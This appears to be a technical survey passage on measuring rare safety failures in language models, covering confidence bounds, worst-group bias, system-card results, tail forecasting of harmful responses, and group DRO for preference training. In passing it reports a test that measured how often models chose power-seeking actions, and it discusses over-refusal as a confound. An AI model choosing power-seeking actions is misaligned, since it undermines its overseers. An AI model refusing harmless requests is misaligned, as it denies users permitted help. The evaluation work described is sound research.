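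CVaR needs several responses per prompt, because with one response every prompt scores either 0% or 100%. The worst 20% of prompts would then score 0% for any model that fails at least a fifth of the time. Ten responses per prompt are better but still exaggerate the failure rate on the worst prompts. If the true failure rate were 10% on every prompt in a large test set, the worst tenth of the prompts would appear to fail 28% of the time because of unlucky samples. To avoid this, the developer can use one batch of responses to pick the worst prompts and a second batch to score them.

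### How many tests are enough

A model that fails with probability $p$ on each independent test passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes such a run only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Passing 100 tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of about 3%. A model that fails 2.9% of the time would pass all 100 about once in 19 tries. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1% takes 300 tests without a failure. Lowering it to one in a thousand, the rate at which the model in the previous section gave a dangerous number of paracetamol tablets, takes 3,000. Even then, the bound covers only prompts like those in the test. A revision to the GPT-6 Astra card adds that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

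The tests also have to be independent. Three thousand responses to the paracetamol question are 3,000 tests of that question, but they are only one test of how the model handles questions about medicines. If a developer samples $k$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the results are about as informative as

$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. With 100 prompts, 10 responses each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 responses are worth about 182. For a group's score, extra prompts are therefore better value than extra responses.

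Once a test turns up some failures, the developer can report a Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that works fairly well in small samples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the safety training of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. The team's earlier tests had 16 harmful requests, which they note is too few to separate a score of 93.8% from one of 75%. The Wilson intervals for those scores overlap, running from 72% to 99% and from 51% to 90%. They therefore expanded the test to 218 requests. The final model refused 97.2% of these, with an interval from 94.1% to 98.7%.

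*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

When failures are rare, grading mistakes can outnumber them. An automatic check counted six failures among the 218 responses, but Menezes and colleagues read all six and found only one real failure. They also found that, on another benchmark, their language-model judge returned refusals instead of scores for two of the six safety questions, regardless of the response. The average therefore covered only four questions, without any warning, and eight of the project's earlier reports had the same gap. Human graders are imperfect too, and the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI's 2025 report agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

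### Why the worst of many small groups looks too bad

Suppose a model has the same true failure rate of 10% on each of 20 groups of prompts, and the developer tests 50 prompts per group. By chance, the measured failure rate will average about 18.5% in the worst group and about 3% in the best, a gap of more than 15 points even though the groups don't differ. With 1,000 prompts per group, the worst group's measured rate would average about 12%.

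The bias arises because the developer picks the group after seeing the scores, and a group is more likely to come last if its sample was unlucky. The developer can remove the bias by testing the lowest-scoring group again on new prompts and reporting only the second score, which will still reflect any real weakness but mostly exclude the effect of luck in the first sample. If there are too few new prompts for a retest, a correction for multiple comparisons at least raises the standard of evidence. Menezes and colleagues used one when they compared their model with four others.

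The same bias can make a training method look better than it is. If a developer picks the worst-scoring group of prompts, trains on it and tests again, that group's score will tend to rise even if the training did nothing. A fair comparison requires running the same second test on a control model trained in the ordinary way.

### Ordinary and harder tests side by side

Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are detailed enough for readers to look for the worst category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists scores on difficult conversations in eight categories. The unweighted mean was almost the same for GPT-5.5 (93.1%) and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol (93.0%), but the lowest score, for gory content, dropped from 80.0% to 70.8%. All the published scores for gore are multiples of 1/65, so that category probably has 65 prompts, and the drop would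 amount to six of them. That could be chance, although two smaller models in the same series scored even lower, at 60.0% and 58.5%. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for sexual content involving minors, where the stakes are much higher, rose from 93.8% to 97.3%.

The card also estimates how often the model would fail in ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final response to each, and graded the results automatically. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 responses per 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI checked the method by using it to simulate GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors in the rarer categories.

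Tests on difficult conversations and tests on ordinary traffic can give different results. On difficult conversations about sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 (94.8% against 94.4%). On ordinary traffic, OpenAI predicted that violations in this category would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. It tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so it should expect about one false alarm per ten categories. Still, a developer who ran only the difficult test would have seen no sign of a problem.

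Difficult test sets also have a selection bias of their own. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model can improve on them partly because its mistakes fall elsewhere. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 provides a rough check:

| Area | Good responses on difficult cases, before and after | Fall in bad responses on difficult cases | Estimated fall in real traffic |
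|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |

In two of the three areas, the improvement on difficult cases was larger than the estimated improvement in traffic. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but differences in grading could also explain it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores for the same update in 13 categories. The lowest score rose by 43 points, from 27.3% to 70.6%, but the two scores are for different categories. Mental health had the lowest score before the update, and threatening harassment, which gained only 5 points, had the lowest after it. Reports of a worst-group score should therefore always name the group.

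One of Anthropic's system cards also reports results on ordinary harmful requests separately from results on harder ones. The GPT-6 Astra card adds a test of harmless requests on sensitive topics, which shows whether a model has become safer only by refusing more.

### Gaps between demographic groups

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) measured whether models protect some groups of people better than others. They wrote 43,961 disguised requests for hateful text about 16 groups, in English and Portuguese, and gave them to 14 models. The groups are the targets of the text, not necessarily the people using the model. The defense rate is the share of requests for which the model did not produce the hateful text.

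Defense rates differed by up to 42 points within the same model. Averaged over the models, the defense rate was 12 points above the mean for English requests aimed at Black people and 8 points below it for those aimed at disabled people. The order of the groups was similar in Portuguese, but the gaps were smaller. Each group had about 2,000 requests in each language, so picking the worst group exaggerates the gap very little. When Brito and colleagues resampled their data, none of the estimates moved by more than about 2.5 points.

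The cause of the gaps is less clear. Brito and colleagues argue that the models have learned to protect groups that are prominent in American public debate, but they did not examine training data. The requests also started from different hateful statements for each group, so the statements about some groups may have been harder to recognize as hateful.

They also report that larger models have wider gaps between groups, which shows why the gap is a poor measure by itself. Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters had an average defense rate of 2% and almost no difference between groups, because it failed for every group. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 16%, with 31% for Black people and 7% for people with mental disabilities. Its gap was wider, but even the 7% was higher than the smaller model's average.

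To test whether protection carries over to new groups, Brito and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model using DPO. In each preference pair, the losing response was the model's own harmful output and the winning response was a refusal written by Google's Gemini. They left every request about Native Americans out of training, then tested the model only on those requests. The defense rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73. When they instead left out one type of disguise, the defense rate on it rose from 0.06 to 0.39.

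These results support the view that training on some prompts can help with others. The carry-over to requests about Native Americans was probably easier than usual, because those requests were hateful in the same way as the training requests and used the same disguises. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that the tests included no harmless requests, so over-refusal could account for part of the gain.

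### Forecasting the worst prompt among tens of thousands

Even a large test set contains far fewer prompts than a popular model receives in a month, so it will probably miss the most dangerous one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how bad that prompt will be, using a five-step method that extrapolates from the worst prompts in the test set.

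1. For each of $m$ test prompts, measure the probability $p$ that a response shows the bad behaviour. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has some small $p$.
2. Turn each probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and puts very small probabilities on a convenient scale.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. If $m=1{,}000$, the highest is roughly the level that 1 prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is the level that 1 in 100 reaches.
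4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ and $a$ is negative.
5. Extend the line to the point where the share is $1/n$, for a deployment of $n$ prompts. This gives a score of $\psi_n=-(\log n+b)/a$, and converting it back gives the forecast, $p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

Suppose the 1-in-100 prompt has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line in step 4 is straight, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A developer could therefore anticipate a prompt that works one time in 60 from a test in which the best attempt worked one time in 10,000.

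The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three families of distributions, and the tail of one of these, the Gumbel family, gives a straight line. The choice of this family rests on an analogy with how language models improve with more computing power, and on how well the forecasts turned out.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using four models from Anthropic. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers calculated $p$ for one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's output probabilities, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of responses. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

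The comparison baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical prompts. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
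| Chance of at least one harmful response overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average. The average error was about 0.7 lower with 1,000 test prompts than with 100. The tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it was less likely to give false reassurance.

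The last row of the table matters because many small risks can add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

A smaller experiment used real sampled responses, with at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Another experiment varied the instructions that gave the model a role, such as medical or sales assistant, and measured how often it chose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

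The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, which is no longer true when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. The test must also be large enough to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight, and with only ten points, a few odd prompts can tilt the line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, so a forecast for a billion prompts would be a much longer extrapolation. A forecast also gives the worst prompt's probability without identifying the prompt, so developers may learn that they should keep looking, but they still have to find the examples to train on.

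### Why training loss is a poor substitute

All of these tests require the model to write responses, which a person or an automated grader must then grade. Training already produces two metrics without this extra work: the loss and the share of preference pairs that the model ranks correctly. But these only measure how the model compares two responses it is given, and it might never write either one itself.

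Menezes and colleagues trained the first generation of their model with DPO for 153 steps on pairs that ranked a refusal above the model's own harmful answer. By the end, the model ranked nearly 100% of the training pairs correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

The numbers are compatible because DPO measures change from the reference model. The average implicit score of the refusals rose to 0.85. With $\beta=0.1$, this means the log-probability of a typical refusal rose by 8.5, making it about 5,000 times as likely as before. If the reference model would have written that refusal one time in a billion, the trained model would write it one time in 200,000. In that case, a user would notice no difference even though the loss had fallen by more than half.

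The test used only 16 requests. By the calculation above, zero refusals in 16 puts an upper bound of 17% on the model's true refusal rate, which is still far below what an accuracy near 100% seems to imply. The result also comes from one small model with a strong tendency to comply, and the DPO training in *Safety Is Not Universal* did change what the model wrote. Good training figures may therefore come with or without better behaviour, and the only way to tell is to check the responses the model generates.

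The team used supervised fine-tuning on written refusals to teach the second-generation model to refuse. One intermediate version refused all 16 harmful requests in the test, but it also refused 17 of 34 harmless ones.

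## Training for the worst labelled group

A developer who has sorted prompts into groups can train the model to lower the highest group loss instead of the mean loss. The standard method is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). It needs a group label on every training example, such as a harm category, a language or the labeller's country.

### The objective and the weights

The average objective weights each group by its share of the data. Group DRO replaces it with

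$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\,\max_q\,\sum_g q_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

where $q$ can be any set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted mean can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it, and reaches that number when all the weight is on it.

Each choice of $q$ describes a mixture of groups that the model might encounter in deployment, and the set of all these mixtures is the ambiguity set. A model with a worst-group loss of 0.4 has a loss of at most 0.4 on every mixture, so the developer doesn't need to know how common each kind of prompt will be. The guarantee doesn't cover changes within a group. If the poisoning prompts in training are mostly about household cleaners, the bound may not hold for prompts about farm chemicals.

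The right-hand side is a two-player game, in which one side picks weights to raise the loss and the other picks model parameters to lower it. Moving all the weight to the worst group at every step can make training unstable, so the usual algorithm changes the weights gradually:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_g}}{\sum_{h}q_h\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_h}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose three groups start with equal weights and the step size is 1:

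| Group | Loss | Starting weight | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.27 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.33 | 3.32 | 0.54 |

The model then takes a gradient step on the loss with the new weights, and the cycle repeats. If the losses never changed, the second update would give weights of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.72, and the fifth would give group C 96% of the total. Normally C's loss falls as its weight grows, and once its loss is below the others, its weight shrinks. A smaller step size makes the weights change more slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the first update would give 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35.

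### The first experiments

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to models that predict the next word. A model trained only on restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When the team added news until it made up 90% of the training text, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Their remedy, topic CVaR, gives more weight to the topics with the highest losses, up to a fixed multiple of each topic's share of the data. The topics came from automatic clustering, not from labels. Topic CVaR reversed 5.5 points of the 11-point rise.

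*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the multiplicative update above for labelled groups and tested it on classifiers that tend to learn shortcuts. In Waterbirds, an image dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the only text dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with words such as "never" are usually contradictions, and the smallest group contains the pairs that have such a word but where one sentence follows from the other.

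| Dataset | Worst group, average training | Worst group, equal weights | Worst group, group DRO | Overall accuracy, average training → group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% → 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 81.4% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The "equal weights" column shows a simpler method that samples every group equally often. It came close to group DRO on the images, but on MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasized the rare group there.

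They also showed theoretically that if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some set of fixed weights leads to the same model as group DRO, though finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so such weights may not exist. In one small example, every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0, while group DRO finds a compromise with a loss of 0.6.

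### Why large models needed strong regularization

These gains depended on regularization, which here means stopping a model from fitting its training data perfectly. With standard settings, the networks classified nearly every training image and sentence correctly, even in the smallest groups. Every group's training loss was therefore close to zero, which left group DRO almost nothing to reduce. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement under these settings, although in their own results it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%.

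They then applied a much stronger penalty on large parameter values. A network under this penalty can't fit every training example, so some errors remain, and the training objective determines which groups they fall in. On CelebA, training on the average loss left them in the smallest group, whose test accuracy fell to 37.8%. Group DRO spread them more evenly and reached 86.7%.

The penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, where the model was BERT, an early language model, but stopping training early did. Group DRO then scored 77.7% on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for average training. Developers of chat models also tend to fine-tune for only a few passes over the data, so they may already have some of the regularization that group DRO needs. They can check by looking at the training losses. The small Brazilian model in the previous section ranked nearly 100% of its DPO training pairs correctly.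 If that was true in every group, reweighting the groups would probably have changed little.

Small groups also tend to have a bigger gap between training and test performance. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. The amount added for a group of 100 examples is ten times the amount for a group of 10,000. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered overall accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

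### Group DRO for preference pairs

Ramesh and colleagues brought group DRO to preference training in 2024. Their GR-DPO minimizes the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of preference pairs from group $g$. They add the group's name to the prompt, so the policy can learn a different response for each group. The algorithm repeats four steps:

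1. Draw a preference pair at random from the whole dataset. Suppose it belongs to group $g$, which has $N_g$ of the $N$ pairs.
2. Compute the pair's loss $\ell$ and multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell N/N_g}$.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the pair's loss, multiplied by $q_gN/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for how seldom a small group comes up. A group with 2% of the pairs appears in one draw out of 50, and each time it counts 50 times as much. (The paper's text leaves out the minus sign when it defines $\ell$ for the algorithm. Anyone who copied that definition would lower the weights of the groups that do worst.)

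DPO still weights the pairs within each group, so a pair gets the most weight when the policy ranks it wrongly and its group has had high losses.

GR-IPO is the same method with a different loss. IPO, or identity preference optimization, replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

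DPO keeps rewarding a larger gap between the winner and the loser, however large the gap already is. IPO sets a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalizes the policy for overshooting it, which is meant to reduce overfitting. The step size for the group weights has to suit the loss, because the two losses can start at very different values. With $\beta=0.01$, the IPO loss starts at 2,500, while the DPO loss always starts at 0.69.

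Ramesh and colleagues prove that the expected worst-group loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the remaining error takes four times as many steps. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, that the loss and its gradient are bounded, and that the parameters stay within a bounded region. These assumptions hold if training changes only the model's last layer, but not if it changes the whole network. The proof covers the average of the parameters over all the steps, but the algorithm returns the final parameters.

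The bound is looser when one group is very small, because the number of steps it requires is proportional to $N/N_g$ for the smallest group. With two groups, it requires 25 times as many steps for a 2% minority as for an even split. This is only an upper limit, so real training may go faster.

### Toy problems and a survey

The first experiments used no language model. Ramesh and colleagues set up a toy problem with two groups, eight possible actions and 300 preference pairs, and compared their methods with ordinary DPO and IPO. They also tested importance sampling, which weights each pair by the inverse of its group's size. They tried three settings:

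| Setting | Result in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| Groups split 20:80, equally easy to learn | The robust methods do slightly better than importance sampling |
| Groups of equal size, one harder to learn | Importance sampling has no effect, and the robust methods do better |
| Groups split 20:80, one harder to learn | The robust methods do clearly better than everything else |

When groups differ only in size, a fixed correction provides most of the benefit. Adaptive weights help more when one group is harder, because group size doesn't indicate difficulty.

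The appendix repeats the tests with other reward features. When both groups used the same features and one group was harder to learn, GR-IPO lowered the worst-group loss but chose worse actions than ordinary IPO. GR-DPO did not have this problem.

The team's test on a real language model used Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, and international survey questions. Each prompt named one of five countries (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China or Japan) and asked for the opinion of people there. The winning response was the most popular answer in that country, and the losing one was another answer picked at random. After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained one copy of the model with IPO and another with GR-IPO, and repeated this with five random seeds.

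GR-IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group, and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups. It did this by shifting weight to the two groups on which the model's rankings were least accurate before preference training. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these groups were Egypt and Japan. They had 570 and 712 questions, more than India's 376 or China's 309, so they would have been hard rather than rare.

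The test has several weaknesses. It has no importance-sampling baseline, so it can't show whether the adaptive weights were needed. The held-out tenth of the data is only about 250 questions, or roughly 30 to 70 per country. The team also tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and the rate it chose for GR-IPO was twice as high.

The groups in this experiment are people with different opinions, not prompts with different levels of danger. Predicting the wrong majority view on a survey question is a mistake, but it doesn't harm anyone. The result therefore shows that group DRO can even out a preference-trained model's performance across groups, but it isn't evidence about safety. The prompts also named the group. Real requests for help don't include a label such as "poisoning", though the model can usually infer the topic from the text.

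Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and about equally difficult. They also warn that focusing on the worst group might be too conservative and reduce average performance.

### A reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains for the worst-off group of labellers. It fits a separate reward model to each group. In every round of reinforcement learning, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest mean score, and updates the policy to raise that score.

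They tested this on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing labellers with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single shared reward model predicted the minority's choices only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. In one pair of groups, a policy trained on a shared reward model beat the original Tulu2-7B by the minority's standards in 45% of comparisons, and the MaxMin policy did so in 60%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts.

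Choosing the group with the lowest score requires scores from different reward models to be comparable. They may not be, because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. Shifting one group's scores could therefore change which group looks worst off. GR-DPO avoids this problem by comparing losses, which depend only on the difference between two scores.

A separate reward model also needs enough data from its own group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the MaxMin experiments with smaller and smaller minorities. The method performed poorly for the minority group when that group made up less than about 20% of the data. Their alternative learns a set of shared features from everyone's preferences and only a few weights for each group. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with MaxMin-RLHF. A harm category with 2% of the training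 pairs would be far below the 20% data threshold, so shared features could matter even more there.

### Whether balancing the groups is enough

Group DRO adds complexity, and simpler methods can do nearly as well. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared it with two ways of balancing the data: sampling every group equally often, and discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest. They used Sagawa's three datasets and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The table shows accuracy on the worst group:

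| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding examples has a slightly higher mean (82.2% against 81.3%), even though it leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Discarding also took about a seventh of the time per pass over the data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. Balancing the groups lowers the worst group's error in a simple linear classifier when the data is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

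Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its shortcut helps with only a small part of the data. Balancing the groups removes the shortcut completely but discards many useful examples, while group DRO can make a milder correction. Preference data may be closer to MultiNLI, since a harm category rarely differs from the others by a single misleading cue. Balancing also leaves little data if the smallest group has only 50 pairs, because a dataset with ten groups would shrink to 500 pairs.

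Their results also depend heavily on how the final model is chosen. For every method in the table, the team used a validation set with group labels to pick the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy. When they picked by average accuracy instead, group DRO's mean score fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ordinary training reached when they picked by worst-group accuracy. A developer with few labels should therefore probably use them for validation first, and try ordinary training and equal sampling before group DRO.

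### The cost to the average

Group DRO lowers the worst group's loss even if many other users get slightly worse responses. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, raising success on the 200 hard prompts from 60% to 80% would prevent 40 failures. If success on the 9,800 ordinary prompts fell by one percentage point, that would cause 98 new ones. The change would be worth making if the hard prompts were about poisonings, but not if they were requests for jokes.

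Ramesh and colleagues describe an adjustable compromise:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\mathcal{L}_g+\chi\max_g\mathcal{L}_g$$

The weights $\mu_g$ define the average the developer wants to protect, and $\chi$ runs from 0 for ordinary training to 1 for full group DRO. Each group's effective weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi q_g$, which can't fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. With $\chi=0.5$ and equal $\mu_g$, the weights in the first example would be 0.27, 0.30 and 0.43 instead of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.54. The right value of $\chi$ depends on the stakes in each group, and Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice to future work.

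### Groups whose loss cannot fall

A more serious problem arises when a group has a high loss that no amount of training can reduce. Suppose labellers compare birthday card jokes, and the response that most people would prefer wins only 60% of the time. Even a policy that matched these preferences perfectly would have a DPO loss of

$$-0.6\ln0.6-0.4\ln0.4\approx0.67$$

Suppose the better response wins 95% of the time when the prompt asks for advice about a poisoning. The lowest possible loss on those prompts is then about 0.20. A policy with a loss of 0.67 on jokes and 0.60 on poisonings can't improve on the jokes, but it could still lower its poisoning loss by about 0.40. Group DRO keeps moving weight to the jokes anyway, because their loss is higher. Its objective is the same whether the poisoning loss is 0.20 or 0.67, and 0.67 is barely below the 0.69 at which DPO starts.

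This problem is even worse in reinforcement learning. If every response to a group's prompts fails, the group has the worst possible score and its weight keeps growing. But with GRPO, the reward gradient on these prompts is zero, however much weight they get.

Oren and colleagues met this problem in 2019. News is less predictable than restaurant reviews, so its loss stays higher however well the model learns it, and their method at first concentrated almost entirely on news. They fixed this by using the excess loss, the difference between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable on it:

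$$\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_g^{*}$$

In the example above, the excess loss is 0 for jokes and 0.40 for poisonings, so the weight moves to the poisonings. Oren and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{L}_g^{*}$ by fitting a simple word-pair model to each topic. If the estimates are all too high by the same amount, the result doesn't change, because only the differences between groups matter. When they removed the $\mathcal{L}_g^{*}$ correction, performance on reviews got worse as the share of news increased.

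For preference pairs, a developer could estimate $\mathcal{L}_g^{*}$ by training a small model on each group alone and measuring its loss on held-out pairs, or by measuring how often several people disagree when they label the same pairs. Both estimates will be rough for a rare group. If the estimate is too high, the model appears to have nothing left to learn from the group, and the group loses its protection.

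In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply similar reasoning to a different kind of uncertainty: the reward model's scores may be wrong. They consider all scores within a certain distance of the model's. Standard DRO would choose the policy with the best worst-case reward, but the paper minimizes the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same scores. If every response to a prompt scores badly, the policy's reward is low but its regret is small.

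Wang and colleagues measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model held out of training. The regret method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO (an older reinforcement learning algorithm) and 0.79 for standard DRO. This supports the idea that a robust method should compare performance with what is achievable. It isn't evidence about rare prompts, because the uncertainty is over rewards, not groups. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a fully flexible policy, their problem splits into a separate one for each prompt, so the method doesn't determine how much one kind of prompt should count against another.

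### Harm categories as groups

Recent papers have extended DRO to other kinds of groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses difficulty bands as groups, and *TPO* (2026) is a form of robust DPO for diverse users and deployment settings. The most relevant test for safety would use harm categories as groups. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no such test, but it used a single query and covered excerpts from only nine papers, so someone may well have run one.

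*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) gives some reason to try group DRO on harm categories. It reports that safety training made a 4-billion-parameter model more robust to attack in some categories but had little effect, or even backfired by one measure, in others. The 16 groups in the hate-speech dataset of Brito and colleagues would be another natural place to try group DRO, since they already have labels and there are large gaps between them.

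Some safety training treats kinds of prompt differently without looking for the worst group. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* gives priority to safety in the reward for harmful prompts, and also rewards usefulness and honesty in responses to harmless ones. It applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, which leaves the policy free to change its responses to harmful ones. The developer sets these differences in advance, and they don't adapt if one harm category falls behind the rest.

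A developer applying group DRO to harm categories would have to choose the groups carefully, because the method gives more weight to groups with high loss, regardless of the stakes. One option is to take the maximum only over high-stakes groups and keep the ordinary average for everything else, so that a high loss on requests for jokes can't take weight away from requests about poisoning. It would also make sense to include a group of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with pairs that prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. If the model started refusing everything, the loss on that group would rise, and so would its weight.

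## Robust training when nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example. Labelling 100,000 preference pairs at ten seconds each takes about 280 hours, and the method then protects only the groups that someone thought to define. Researchers have therefore tried to infer groups from which examples the model gets wrong, what rewards its responses earn, or how often it solves a problem. They can use these signals to find prompts that are hard for the model, but not to tell dangerous mistakes from harmless ones.

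### A first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method for classifiers with two steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited time and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies.
2. Train a second model on the same data, but count each example in $E$ $u$ times:

$$u\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i$$

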